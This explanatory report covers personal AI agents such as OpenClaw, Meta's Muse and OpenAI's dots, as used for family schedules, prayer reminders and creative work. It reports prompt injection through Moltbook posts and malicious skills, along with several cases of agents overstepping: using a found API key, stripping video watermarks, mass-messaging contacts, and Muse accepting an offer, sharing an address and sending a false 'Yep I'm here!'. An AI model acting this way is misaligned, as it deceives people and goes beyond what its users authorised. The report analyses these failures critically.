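# Personal AI agents in family, religious and creative life: delegation, consent and oversight

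## What a personal agent is and how it works

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person through that person's accounts, devices and messages. An ordinary chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. A personal agent can also send emails, fill in forms and publish posts, and it can do some of this unprompted while the user (the person who set it up) is asleep or at work. Hobbyists ran the first widely known personal agents on their own computers in the winter of 2025–26. By December 2026, Meta and OpenAI each offered one to the general public.

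### The AI-Noon case

In January 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander looked through Moltbook, a new social network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, he described an agent there whose user, Ainun Najib, had it "remind the family to pray 5x a day" and make animated mathematics videos in Indonesian.

Najib's agent also posted elsewhere on the site. When another agent wrote about running on a different language model, Najib's agent replied first and offered an Islamic perspective. When an agent wrote that it felt it had a sister, Najib's agent replied that Islamic jurisprudence would probably count the tie as real kinship. A few days later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Alexander called the agent AI-Noon (he also spells it Al-Noon), ranked it among the most prolific on the site and wrote that it had taken on "the personality of a Muslim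 jurist". An agent called Eudaemon_0 adopted its contrast between *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (piety for show) and repeated it in post after post.

The record consists mostly of a profile, some posts, and a tweet in which Najib wrote that his agent had met another Indonesian's agent and made the introduction. Alexander takes the tweet as a sign that Najib approved of the agent discussing his affairs in public. The tweet does suggest that Najib knew and didn't mind, but it doesn't establish that he or his family agreed beforehand to a public profile that mentions the family's prayers.

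How Najib configured the agent is undocumented. Alexander's two posts don't identify the model behind it, the instructions Najib wrote, the source of the prayer times or the app that carried the reminders. The reminders went to the family according to the first post, but to Najib himself according to the second. Whether they arrived on time is also unknown.

The jurist's voice has at least two possible explanations. Alexander suggests that the agent's job shaped it. A language model's output depends on all the text in its context, so notes about prayer times and a Muslim household would make Islamic references more likely. He adds that there is no evidence the agent has a religion, and that the effect might last only until its context changes. Alternatively, Najib may simply have told it to write that way. Alexander thinks a user's prompt explains why OpenRabbi, another agent on the site,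 wrote as a stock rabbi. He searched Twitter for the prompts people had given their Moltbook agents and found only a handful, mostly variants of "go viral" or "be crazy", and none was Najib's. Without Najib's instruction files, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

### The parts

The core of a personal agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, the model can't send a message or look at a calendar. Ordinary software around it supplies those abilities by running a loop. The software gathers the user's instructions, some stored notes, any new messages and a list of available tools, and passes them to the model as text. The model produces either a reply or a request, in a fixed format, to use one of the tools. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop repeats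 until the model produces no further request.

Simon Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, relays an example of what the loop makes possible. OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that people install themselves. One OpenClaw agent received a voice message before its designer had programmed it to handle them. The agent converted the recording to a standard audio format with a common utility, found an API key for OpenAI (a password that lets software use OpenAI's services), and used the key to send the recording off for transcription. No programmer had written that sequence. The model produced one step, the software returned the result, and the model produced the next.

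The agent had access to the key, meaning that it was technically able to read and use it. It had authority only if its user had permitted that use, and nothing in the loop checks for that permission unless someone builds a check.

Tools are whatever the software can run for the model, such as a search, a calendar, a mail account, a web browser or a command line. General-purpose tools let an agent do much more than single-purpose ones. One agent wrote on Moltbook that its user had connected it to his Android phone from a remote server, so it could wake the phone, open any app, tap, swipe and scroll through TikTok.

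A model keeps nothing from one session to the next and can take in only a limited amount of text at once. As memory, the software saves notes about the user and past work, usually in files, and feeds them back in later. When a session grows too long, the software compresses the older part into a summary, and details can drop out. In the Chinese post that AI-Noon answered, another agent complained about losing details this way and wrote that it had registered a second Moltbook account after losing track of the first. Because the notes are stored outside the model, a user can also replace the model and keep the notes. The agent then has the same name and history but writes rather differently. In the post about changing models, an agent called Pith described itself as sharper, faster and more literal on the new one.

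A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with code, that is added to an agent so it can do a new task. In OpenClaw, a skill is a zip file of plain text and optional scripts, and users share thousands of them on a public site. Installing one takes no programming because the model reads the instructions like any other text. This also makes malicious skills easy to install, and Willison notes that the scripts can steal a user's cryptocurrency.

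The last two parts are the message channel and the scheduled wake-up. A message channel is the app the user and the agent talk through. OpenClaw agents work across services such as WhatsApp and Telegram (Techweez, 2026), so instructions to the agent sit in the same list of chats as messages from relatives. A scheduled wake-up is a timer that starts the loop without a message from the user. In OpenClaw's version, the heartbeat, the software wakes the model at intervals and has it read a list of periodic tasks to see whether any are due. These tasks are standing instructions, which the agent carries out repeatedly without the user giving them again.

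### One reminder, step by step

Since Najib's own configuration is unknown, what follows is an illustration of how a setup with OpenClaw's parts could handle a prayer reminder.

1. The user types an instruction into the chat: remind the family group shortly before each prayer. The model requests a tool that writes to files, and the software adds the instruction to the periodic task list, with the family's city and the name of the group chat.
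2. Some hours later the timer fires. Nobody has written anything. The software collects the task list, the stored notes, the current time and the list of tools, and calls the model.
3. Prayer times follow the sun, so they shift from day to day and differ between cities. The model requests a lookup, and the software returns the day's times. The sunset prayer is at 17:52.
4. The clock reads 17:45, and the notes contain no record of a reminder for this prayer. The model drafts a line in Indonesian and requests the messaging tool, with the family group as the address.
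5. The software sends the line through the user's messaging account. If the user has set up an approval request, a pause in which the agent asks the user to allow or refuse an action, it comes just before this step.
6. The model requests one more change to the notes, to record that the sunset reminder has gone out. Without that entry, a wake-up five minutes later would send it again.

A prayer-time app does this job with a table and an alarm, without a language model. The agent is more flexible, because the user can ask it in plain words to add a grandmother to the group, leave out the midday reminder on school days, or attach a short verse on Fridays. But steps 3, 4 and 6 all depend on the model making the right request at the right moment. The timing of the wake-ups also matters, because an agent that checked its list only every four hours would come close to a prayer time mostly by luck.

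There is a little evidence of how this works in practice, and it is unfavourable. City AM's *AI just created its own religion. Should we be worried about Moltbook?* reports that a company founder tried the software, then called Moltbot, for simple morning reminders. The reminders were wrong and eventually stopped. The article gives no cause, but given the steps above, the model could have caused the first fault by producing a time from its training data without looking it up, and an overwritten task list could have caused the second. This is one anonymous anecdote about early software, but reminders are among the easiest tasks people give a personal agent.

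### A public post through the same loop

Moltbook, where AI-Noon posted, is built like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in topic forums called submolts. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht created it in January 2026. Many of the agents there ran on OpenClaw, according to Fortune (2026). Agents read and write through an API, an interface for software, instead of a web page with buttons, which makes the site easy for them to use and awkward for people. Willison's capture of the home page on 30 January listed 32,912 agents, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments. Within days, Alexander put the number of posts at 100,000.

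An agent joins Moltbook through a skill. The user sends the agent a link to a file on moltbook.com and asks it to follow the instructions there. The agent then downloads four files into its skills folder and registers an account. The site returns a claim link, which the agent passes to the user, and the user posts a tweet to prove that the agent is theirs. The most important instruction in the skill is for the agent to add an entry to its own periodic task list: if four hours or more have passed since the last Moltbook check, fetch a specific file from moltbook.com, follow it, and record the time of the check in memory.

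From then on a public post goes the way of the prayer reminder. The timer fires and the software calls the model with the task list and the notes. Four hours have passed, so the model requests the file from moltbook.com, then a selection of recent posts. It drafts a comment. A tool sends the comment to the site, and the model has the time written into the notes. The user may have slept through all of it. (The user may also have dictated the comment word for word, since people can have their agents post for them, and a reader of the site usually can't tell.)

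An agent uses the same timer, model and memory to message a handful of relatives as it does to post on a site that anyone can read, and it may well use the same command-line tool. Only the address differs, so if the user wants the agent to treat the two differently, somebody has to add a rule. The rule matters more because the memory is shared. An agent that has to fill in a profile will naturally draw on its notes about its work, and if its work is reminding a family to pray, the family's religious practice ends up on the profile. AI-Noon's profile may have come about in this way, or Najib may have written it himself.

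The two traces do differ in whose instructions the agent follows. In the reminder, the instructions come from the user. In the Moltbook check, they come from someone else's file, which the user agreed to once and the agent fetches again every time. Whoever controls moltbook.com can therefore change what thousands of agents do without any action by their users. Willison commented that people had better hope the site's owner never abuses that position or gets hacked. Outsiders can also try to control an agent through the posts it reads. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent treats text it was only meant to read as an instruction. One Moltbook account named SamAltman left such attempts in comments on hundreds of posts, apparently to make other agents switch themselves off.

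### From hobby software to mass products

OpenClaw began as a personal project of the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. He first called it Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot after trademark trouble with Anthropic, whose models are called Claude, and renamed it OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Willison and DW both described it as about two months old at that point, which puts the launch in late November 2025, but Alexander dated it to the very end of December. The public noticed it only in January. By January 30, more than 114,000 people had starred it on GitHub, the site where developers share code, and Techweez reported two million visitors in one week.

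Stars and visits measure curiosity rather than use. Installing the agent took technical skill. Some people bought a separate small computer for it so that it couldn't wreck their main one, then connected it to their private email anyway. Willison wrote about it with evident enthusiasm but had not dared to install it. A Platformer journalist did install it, and concluded in *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* that the promise of an agent working around the clock was "a mirage" and that the software was unsafe without serious expertise and oversight.

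Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*, which draws on Reuters reporting, Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw and postponed an April release to make it more secure. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists familiar parts: a model (Muse Spark), a browser, a memory, and a message channel in WhatsApp or the Muse app. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. The main change from OpenClaw is that each Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres, so the user has nothing to install and Meta maintains the system. The basic version is free, and subscriptions for heavier use cost $20 and $100 a month.

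Muse's user base grew quickly, though the published figures measure different things. About three weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data showing that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, on Meta's third-quarter earnings call, claimed more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada since the launch, with around 25% active on a given day. The larger number presumably includes people who tried Muse once and left. If the 25% applies to all of them, about 2.5 million people were using Muse every day within two months. Shopping was the most common use, ahead of personal productivity and connections to email and calendars.

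Meta launched its AI agent, Muse, in the United Kingdom in November. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) describes agreements with Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and other companies that make it easier for Muse to use their apps and websites, and a voluntary monitoring scheme that Meta agreed with the UK's data protection regulator. The uses that Meta reports include school calendars. Meta's employees had also reported some odd failures internally, including a case in which Muse delivered a message containing random bank account balances. Most of these problems apparently came from a single bug, which Meta has since fixed.

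OpenAI introduced its version, dots, at its developer conference in the same month as Muse. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps the user chooses to connect. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026) reports that users at first needed a ChatGPT Pro plan, from $100 a month, or one of certain business plans, and that dots were not available to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) reports that on 19 November OpenAI began a small trial on the $20 Plus plan and opened dots to all Business Standard users. By then dots could work with over 4,000 apps.

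The general release to Plus subscribers worldwide followed on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also announced that dots were opening to the European countries that had been left out and would be on by default for organisations on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI gave no date for free accounts. Dots ask the user before important actions, though OpenAI has cut down on repeat questions about actions the user has already allowed. Their memory is separate from that of ordinary ChatGPT and harder to edit. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* found that a user can't delete a single memory without deleting the whole dot.

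The number of people who use a dot is harder to establish than the number who could. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports more than 100 million paying ChatGPT customers across consumer and business plans, but that figure includes people who have never set up a dot.

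## What people hand over: family tasks, religious reminders and creative work

Calendars, alarms and chatbots already do part of most tasks that people give a personal agent at home. The agent mostly adds the ability to gather information from several places itself, which helps a lot with some tasks and very little with others.

### Family tasks

Three of the fullest household accounts come from OpenClaw users. Glaser's *Personal AI is Already Here (And You're Probably Not Ready)* describes three weeks with Lollo, an agent that runs on a small computer in his living room and that his family can also message. A writer on Zight's company blog set up an agent named Cleo for his family on an old laptop. The developer KrauseFx saw the software in December 2025, when its creator added him to a WhatsApp group with an early version.

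Shared schedules are the most common starting point. At 8:00 every morning, Cleo merges its user's work, personal and family calendars into one summary and adds his sleep score from a Garmin watch. Lollo sends its summary at 7:45 and includes the weather for the hours when the family walks the dog. On the evening before rubbish collection, Lollo also sends a reminder of which bins to put out, though a repeating calendar entry could do that just as well. The agents improve on a calendar by merging information and entering data. When Cleo's user texts it about a child's Saturday game, Cleo adds the game to the family calendar without anyone opening the app.

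KrauseFx connected the calendar to his home. His fiancée works day and night shifts at a hospital, and the bathroom is freezing at 5:30 in the morning. Every morning at 5:00, a scheduled job checks the calendar for a day shift. If it finds one, it triggers a home-automation routine that turns on the lights and an infrared heater. After a night shift, the system ventilates the bedroom and sets the shades and lights for sleep. Once built, the job barely needs a language model, because it only looks for one type of entry in one calendar.

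Meal planning involves messier information, and the model is more useful there. Lollo keeps a list of what is in the kitchen, drawn from voice messages, photographed receipts and forwarded order confirmations, and suggests dishes the family can cook from it. A chatbot can also suggest dishes, but someone has to tell it what food is in the house. Cleo reads a spreadsheet of meals the family has approved, lists the ingredients and fills an online grocery cart, which the author checks with his wife before paying.

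*What People Are Building*, a page of users' posts that OpenClaw collected when it was called Moltbot, has more examples. One couple's agent planned their meals for all of 2026, with shopping lists sorted by store and aisle and a weather forecast for picking grilling nights. The man who posted about it imagined it would save at least an hour a week, but he wrote that on the night they built it. Another man's agent ordered groceries at the request of his cleaner, who had sent him a message. It logged in to the supermarket with a stored password, read the security code from his text messages and put the items in his basket, which no calendar or chatbot could have done.

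The agent does more unprompted when it handles travel. KrauseFx sees little value in having an agent make the booking, so his agent works on what comes after. A scheduled job finds confirmations in emails he has labelled "Travel" and writes them to files. A second agent, with read-only access to those files, posts to a Telegram group for travel. It sends the checkout time the evening before, the gate and seat around boarding, and a packing list that depends on whether the trip is a trek or a city break. It also reports gaps, such as a night without a hotel, which an ordinary calendar can't do because a missing booking has no entry to attach an alert to.

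With health logs, the agent mostly saves typing. Cleo's user texts that he has taken his medication, and Cleo records the dose in a spreadsheet. It also sends medication reminders and keeps a list of outstanding screenings and follow-up appointments. Logging by text allows a new kind of error, because the model can confirm an entry even if the row is wrong, and the user may not see the row as he would if he filled it in by hand. The author doesn't say whether he has ever compared the log with what he took.

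Glaser also sends Lollo photographs of letters and bills. The agent reads the date, sender and amount, renames the file and puts it in a folder. Months later, somebody can ask which insurance policies the family has for the toddler, and Lollo searches the archive for the answer. Much of this information concerns relatives who didn't set up the agent.

All three men limited what their agents could do. Glaser gave Lollo access to his email and found it extraordinarily useful, but switched it off because of the risk of prompt injection. KrauseFx wanted read-only access to his messages, and his nightly archiving job skips conversations he has never replied to. Cleo needs approval to use iMessage.

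These users are satisfied and have the skills to repair their own setups, and Glaser hosts an OpenClaw meetup. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw 104 errands in a simulated world of shops, clinics and acquaintances, with three attempts at each. It completed 42% of the attempts. The researchers work for a competitor, Wajo, whose own assistant completed 71%, and they acknowledge that OpenClaw had fewer tools. They also built setbacks into the errands, such as a vendor who never writes back, so the test was harder than preparing a morning summary.

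One of the failures they describe would matter in any household. When the simulated user put off a decision until after the weekend, a model with only basic instructions sometimes offered to set a reminder and then didn't set one. The reply seems helpful, so the user stops thinking about the decision and never gets the reminder.

### Religious reminders

Setting the right time is the hard part of a prayer reminder. The reminder otherwise needs only a line of text and a recipient, so it looks simpler than any of these tasks.

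*MacAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents on Apple computers, reproduces the standing text that OpenClaw passes to its model. For reminders, the text directs the model to cron, a scheduler that starts a job at a set time. The model writes the reminder when it schedules the job and words it to make sense when it arrives. This works well for a dentist's appointment but badly for prayers, because in Jakarta the start of the dawn prayer shifts by about 40 minutes over the year. If an agent scheduled five fixed reminders once, they would gradually drift from the prayer times, so it needs a daily job that reschedules them.

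Those times come from astronomy plus a religious judgement. The dawn prayer (*Subuh* in Indonesian) begins at true dawn, when the first light spreads along the horizon. Timetables express this as an angle α, the number of degrees by which the sun is still below the horizon. The sun's height h above the horizon follows from

sin h = sin φ · sin δ + cos φ · cos δ · cos H

where φ is the latitude, δ is the sun's declination (the latitude at which it stands overhead that day), and H is the angle through which the Earth has to turn between that moment and solar noon. Setting h to −α and solving for H gives an angle in degrees. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so dividing by 15 gives the time T between dawn and solar noon in hours:

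T = (1/15) · arccos[(−sin α − sin φ · sin δ) / (cos φ · cos δ)]

At an equinox, δ is zero and the expression in brackets simplifies to −sin α / cos φ. Jakarta's latitude is φ = −6.2°, so cos φ is 0.9942. With α = 18°, the bracket is −0.3108, the angle is 108.11° and T is 7.207 hours. With α = 20°, the bracket is −0.3440, the angle is 110.12° and T is 7.342 hours. The two values of T differ by 0.134 hours, or about 8 minutes. On the March equinox, solar noon in Jakarta is almost exactly at 12:00, so the clock times are easy to work out.

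| Angle | Who uses it | Time before solar noon | Dawn in Jakarta, March equinox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | Indonesia's Ministry of Religious Affairs, Nahdlatul Ulama | 7 h 20 min | 04:40 |
| 18° | Muhammadiyah, Muslim World League | 7 h 12 min | 04:48 |
| 15° | Islamic Society of North America | 7 h 0 min | 05:00 |

(Official timetables usually add a minute or two as a safety margin.)

Nahdlatul Ulama and Muhammadiyah are Indonesia's two largest Muslim organisations. Muhammadiyah also used 20° until December 2020, when its scholars chose 18° after observatories at its universities measured the brightness of the sky before dawn. The two organisations disagree about when the first light appears, so a better calculation won't settle the question for a family.

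A Muhammadiyah family that receives the Ministry's time may pray before dawn by their own organisation's reckoning, and a prayer said before its time doesn't count. In Ramadan the fast begins at dawn, so a family that follows the Ministry but receives the later 18° time could still be eating eight minutes into the fast.

If the user types only "remind the family before each prayer", the agent looks up the times on a website or through a prayer-time service, and that source uses a default angle. The family now follows one side of a religious disagreement, though nobody in the house chose it and the user may not know there was a choice. An ordinary prayer app also has a default, but its settings screen normally shows the method. With an agent, the angle is in a tool request that the user has no reason to read.

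The rule for timing the afternoon prayer is also a setting, like the dawn angle. Most schools of Islamic law start the prayer when an object's shadow is longer than it was at noon by the object's height. Under the dominant view in the Hanafi school, which is widespread in Turkey and South Asia, the prayer starts when the shadow is longer by twice the height. In Jakarta on an equinox, the two rules give times 67 minutes apart.

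Location can also matter more than the angle. Surabaya is in the same time zone as Jakarta but almost six degrees further east, so dawn arrives there about 24 minutes earlier. A single dawn time sent to a family group with members in both cities will be wrong for some of them. In London, the sun never sinks 18° below the horizon between late May and late July. The bracket in the formula then falls below −1, so the arccosine has no value and the software has to switch to one of several substitute rules.

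The user can fix this by telling the agent, in one sentence, which timetable the family follows and which city each person lives in. The agent keeps both in memory.

### Creative work

Creative work runs from having an idea through drafting and production to uploading the result, and an agent adds something different at each stage.

Keeping track of ideas requires the least from the model. When Glaser thinks of something while walking the dog, he sends Lollo a voice message, and Lollo adds the thought, with the date, to a new or existing file for that idea. As thoughts accumulate, Lollo groups them and writes questions in the file for him to find later. With a voice recorder, he would have to sort the recordings himself. Participants in *VisionClaw* (2026), a study of an agent that runs through smart glasses, saved research ideas by voice, and some dictated abstracts that the agent formatted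 as documents. A user on Moltbot's page logs ideas during the day, has a scheduled job explore one overnight, and reviews the results in the morning.

For drafting, a chatbot is nearly as useful as an agent, whose one advantage is that it already has the user's notes. The Zight author coaches lacrosse, and on practice days Cleo uses his notes from the last session to draft a printable plan for the next one. The plan always ends with a competitive drill, which is a rule he set. Another user has his agent draft social media posts in his own voice. Neither man's account includes an independent judgement of the drafts.

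Turning a draft into a finished product usually takes several tools in a row. One parent's agent built an illustrated version of the word game Mad Libs for a ten-year-old while the family was out. Another user told his agent to make videos, and it invented an online influencer with messy hair and a grey hoodie without a reference picture from him. According to the same post, the agent had learned a day earlier to remove the watermarks from videos made with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. Those watermarks help viewers recognise AI-made video.

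To make an animated mathematics lesson like AI-Noon's, an agent could request a clip from a video model, which produces convincing pictures but may draw the wrong curve or garble an equation. It could also write and run a program that draws every frame, then add a generated spoken commentary. Code is the better choice for mathematics because the program plots the function it contains, and a person can check that function. The explanation can still be bad, and the video will look just as polished, so someone who knows the subject still has to watch it.

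An agent needs access to an account to upload creative work, and uploading puts the work in front of strangers. One user on Moltbot's page rebuilt his whole website by messaging the agent from bed while he watched Netflix. The agent moved 18 posts and changed the settings that direct visitors to the site, and he never opened his laptop. A chatbot would have left those last steps to him, giving him a natural chance to review the work.

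### How common these uses are

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest count of what people ask general-purpose agents to do. The researchers studied Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has a built-in agent. They drew a random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent between 9 July and 22 October 2025. Software classified every request in which the agent took control of the browser or acted in a connected app.

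Personal use made up 55% of these requests, professional use 30% and educational use 16%. By topic, productivity came first with 36%, followed by learning (21%), media (16%) and shopping (10%). The most frequent single task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Personal use covers any request outside work and study, not just family tasks, and its largest subtopic was shopping for goods.

Family and creative tasks are scattered across the categories. They include creating calendar events, planning trips, editing multimedia and creating social media posts. YouTube accounted for 7% of requests, but the video tasks are searching, summarising, playing and navigating videos and managing playlists, with none for uploading. People in arts, entertainment and design were 9.1% of Comet's users but made only 6.9% of agent requests, so these creative workers used the agent less than the average user.

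Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their users were early adopters, probably more technical than most people, and that the software's labels for personal, professional and educational use matched a set of reference labels 83% of the time. A more important limit for personal agents is that Comet's data record requests that a user typed at a desktop computer, so a standing instruction that runs every morning for a year would leave little trace. The data also predate OpenClaw, Muse and dots.

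*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the main study of everyday OpenClaw use, is newer and examines a different question, what users care about when an agent acts for them. The researchers collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names. A language model screened these for first-person experience. GPT-5 mini then labelled each remaining post with one main value (something a person considers important in life), the part of the agent involved, whether the value was met, and any result for the user. This left 73,093 posts and 21 values, and the researchers sorted the values into six groups.

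| Value group | What it covers | Posts in which the value was met |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Operation | The user's own goals and state while the agent acts | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Whether users can see, approve and answer for what the agent does | 53.9% |
| Affordable Operation | The money and resources the agent consumes | 47.9% |
| Dependable Operation | Whether the service holds up and can be repaired | 46.9% |
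| Bounded Reach | What the agent may access and who controls that | 44.4% |
| Equitable Access | Who can use the agent at all | 42.8% |

Across all posts, the value users wrote about was met in 54.6%. The rate was 76% in posts about time, 68% in posts about whether the agent got the task done, and 29% in posts about the work of supervising the agent. Supervision was mostly negative in all six groups. Ma and colleagues use the term "value-sensitive delegation" for the link between what users care about and the limits they set on the agent's work, such as what it may spend, what it may access and when it must ask.

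Two of their findings apply to reminders. Some users reported that a finished run no longer meant the work was done, so they went back to checking it themselves, which removes much of the point of a reminder. Others found charges for work they hadn't asked for. One user was paying for the agent to wake up 48 times a day just to check whether anything was due.

These percentages describe Reddit posts and don't measure how satisfied users are. People write on Reddit when something has delighted or annoyed them, one person may have written many of the posts, and the posts cover only the first months of a product for enthusiasts. The labels are also less certain than the decimals suggest. Six people checked a sample of 400 posts, but they saw the model's labels before entering their own, and agreement with the model was weaker for the rarer categories. The posts on Moltbot's page were also selected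 by the project itself. Even so, one of them mentions, among boasts about productivity, that the agent got into a loop and sent thousands of messages to someone who had happened to contact the user on WhatsApp.

Neither study shows how many families use an agent for prayer times. Yang and colleagues had no religious category. About 3% of requests fell outside all their topics, but religious use could be higher, since the classifier would probably have filed a prayer reminder under calendar events. Ma and colleagues coded values rather than tasks, so a parent whose prayer reminder never arrived and a programmer whose software update failed could both appear as "dependability, not met".

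Three newer studies don't measure religious use either, and AI-Noon remains a single case. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) analyses use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. In the survey for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people could choose planning and creative tasks as uses for agents, but they would have to report a religious use under "Other". *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, notes that existing research concentrates on platforms based in the United States, which makes a household like Najib's in Indonesia especially easy to miss.

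## How a request becomes permission to act

A user hands over any of these tasks by putting an aim into a sentence or two. The model interprets the words and chooses steps, and the software carries them out on real accounts. The user normally sees only the request and the result.

Details can go missing along the way, like the dawn angle in the prayer reminder, and the agent can also add things. In *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks OpenClaw to summarise recent conversations and write a to-do list. The agent writes the list and, in what they call more advanced scenarios, also carries out some of the items, such as scheduling meetings or sending follow-up messages. The user asked only for a list, and the step from listing a reply to sending one came from the model's interpretation, though some users would be delighted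 to find half the list done.

The user can't fully solve this by approving a plan in advance, because the complete list of steps doesn't exist yet.

### Compared with a human assistant

Economists call the study of delegation between people principal-agent theory. The principal hands over a task and the agent carries it out. Problems arise because the two may want different things and the principal can't watch everything the agent does. For instance, an estate agent on a small commission gains more from a quick sale than from holding out for a slightly better price. The usual remedies are contracts, monitoring and pay that depends on results. No contract covers every case, so human assistants are also guided by common sense and some concern for their jobs.

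Unlike a human assistant, a personal AI agent can't be made more careful by bonuses or the threat of dismissal, though the company behind it has interests of its own. It may have access to ten years of the user's email and still lack information that any assistant in the house would have, such as whether anyone is home. It can also take dozens of steps in less time than a human assistant would need for the first.

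A new employee may avoid asking questions for fear of looking incompetent. A software agent should have an advantage here because it doesn't have that reason to stay quiet, but whether it asks depends on its training, its instructions and the permissions the user has set.

### Access and authority

Passwords and settings determine an agent's access, meaning what it can technically do. Its authority depends on what the user said and what a reasonable person would take it to mean. Access can easily exceed authority because it tends to be granted broadly.

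Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used OpenClaw to send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. Then he gave it access to iMessage. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports Boyd's account that the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts. The iMessage connection made this possible, but Boyd's request for a news digest didn't authorize it.

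Some products let users grant access in smaller pieces. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) explains that a user can let Muse read email without letting it send any. This helps, but it divides access by type of action, while an agent's authority often depends on the content of the action. "Yes, it's still available" and "Yes, I'll take ten dollars" are both messages, but only the second commits the seller to a deal, and a setting that only allows or blocks messages can't permit one and block the other.

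### Errands and standing instructions

If a user asks an agent to run an errand, such as ordering a birthday cake for Saturday, the agent's authority ends with that one order, and the user will soon see whether it worked. A standing instruction continues to authorize actions in circumstances that the user can't foresee, such as when the family travels to a city with different prayer times or someone new joins the group chat.

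Repetition also makes small error rates matter. Suppose each prayer reminder has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of going wrong, independently of the others. With five reminders a day for 30 days, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. Real errors may not be independent. For example, an agent that uses the wrong sun angle to calculate dawn sends a wrong time every morning.

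A standing instruction is safer when it is narrow. PYMNTS's *Meta AI Writes Listings and Sets Prices for Facebook Marketplace Sellers* describes automatic replies to buyers who ask whether an item is still available. Sellers can switch the replies on when they create a listing, and can preview and edit them first, so they know almost exactly what the software will write. Muse, by contrast, can take over much more of the conversation.

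### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, put a Logitech keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He let Muse handle the listing as an experiment. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* uses his screenshots to reconstruct what happened next.

Robb had listed the keyboard for CA$15. Muse accepted a lower offer and gave the buyer Robb's address. The buyer wrote that he would come between 8 and 10 that evening. He reached Robb's building at about 9:15, waited and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account sent an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!" Robb wasn't available and didn't know about the deal. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologised to the buyer from Robb's account and told Robb what had happened.

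Robb at first objected that he had approved neither the deal nor the sharing of his address. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, he went through the records with Meta's team and then added that he had chosen "Allow Always" during setup, when Muse asked for one-time or lasting permission to message interested buyers. The messages followed a template that included a pickup address Robb had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting a particular offer.

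| What Muse did | What Robb had permitted | What he had only made possible | What a competent human would have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered buyers | Automatic messages to interested buyers | Messages with any content | Nothing, for routine questions |
| Accepted a low offer | Nothing clear; he expected a question first | Agreeing to a price by message | "He's offering less. Will you take it?" |
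| Gave out the address | Its use in the pickup template | Sending it before he had agreed to a sale | "Can I give him your home address?" |
| Arranged an evening pickup | Nothing clear | Agreeing to a time by message | "Will you be home between 8 and 10?" |
| Wrote "Yep I'm here!" | Nothing that covers a false statement | An automatic reply with no check on where he was | "He's downstairs. Are you coming?" |
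| Apologised in his name | Perhaps, as another message to a buyer | Writing to the buyer before telling Robb | "He left angry. What should I tell him?" |

Sharing the address is the hardest step to judge. Robb typed it into a template for buyers, so he presumably meant some buyer to receive it. Most people would understand, without being told, that the buyer should get the address only after the seller has agreed to the sale and the time. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the template included this condition.

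The agent's authority over the price is also less clear than it seems. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes a gap between permission for a task and approval of the actions within it. Talking to buyers about a sale includes talking about price, and some sellers would be happy for an agent to sell a CA$15 keyboard without consulting them. Others would want to approve every offer. "Handle the listing" is consistent with either preference, so the seller needed to state a minimum price or the agent needed to ask.

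The message at 9:27 was a different kind of mistake, because the statement would have been false even if Robb had given Muse complete authority over the sale.

Meta has a safeguard that might have caught some of this. A separate security agent, Sentinel, checks Muse's actions against the user's permissions. According to SiliconANGLE, the user gets an approval request only if Sentinel finds no existing policy that authorises the action. If that is how it worked here, "Allow Always" would have been the matching policy for every message, including one that accepted an offer. This is an inference, since the screenshots don't show why Muse acted as it did. In the UK version, users must approve every purchase, but Robb was selling, so that rule might not have helped either.

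According to SMARTmania, Meta said its review found no breach of its existing privacy rules, and Robb said the company had promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly. Meta's finding is compatible with Robb's complaint, because Muse could have stayed within the permission the software recorded and still gone beyond what Robb thought he had granted.

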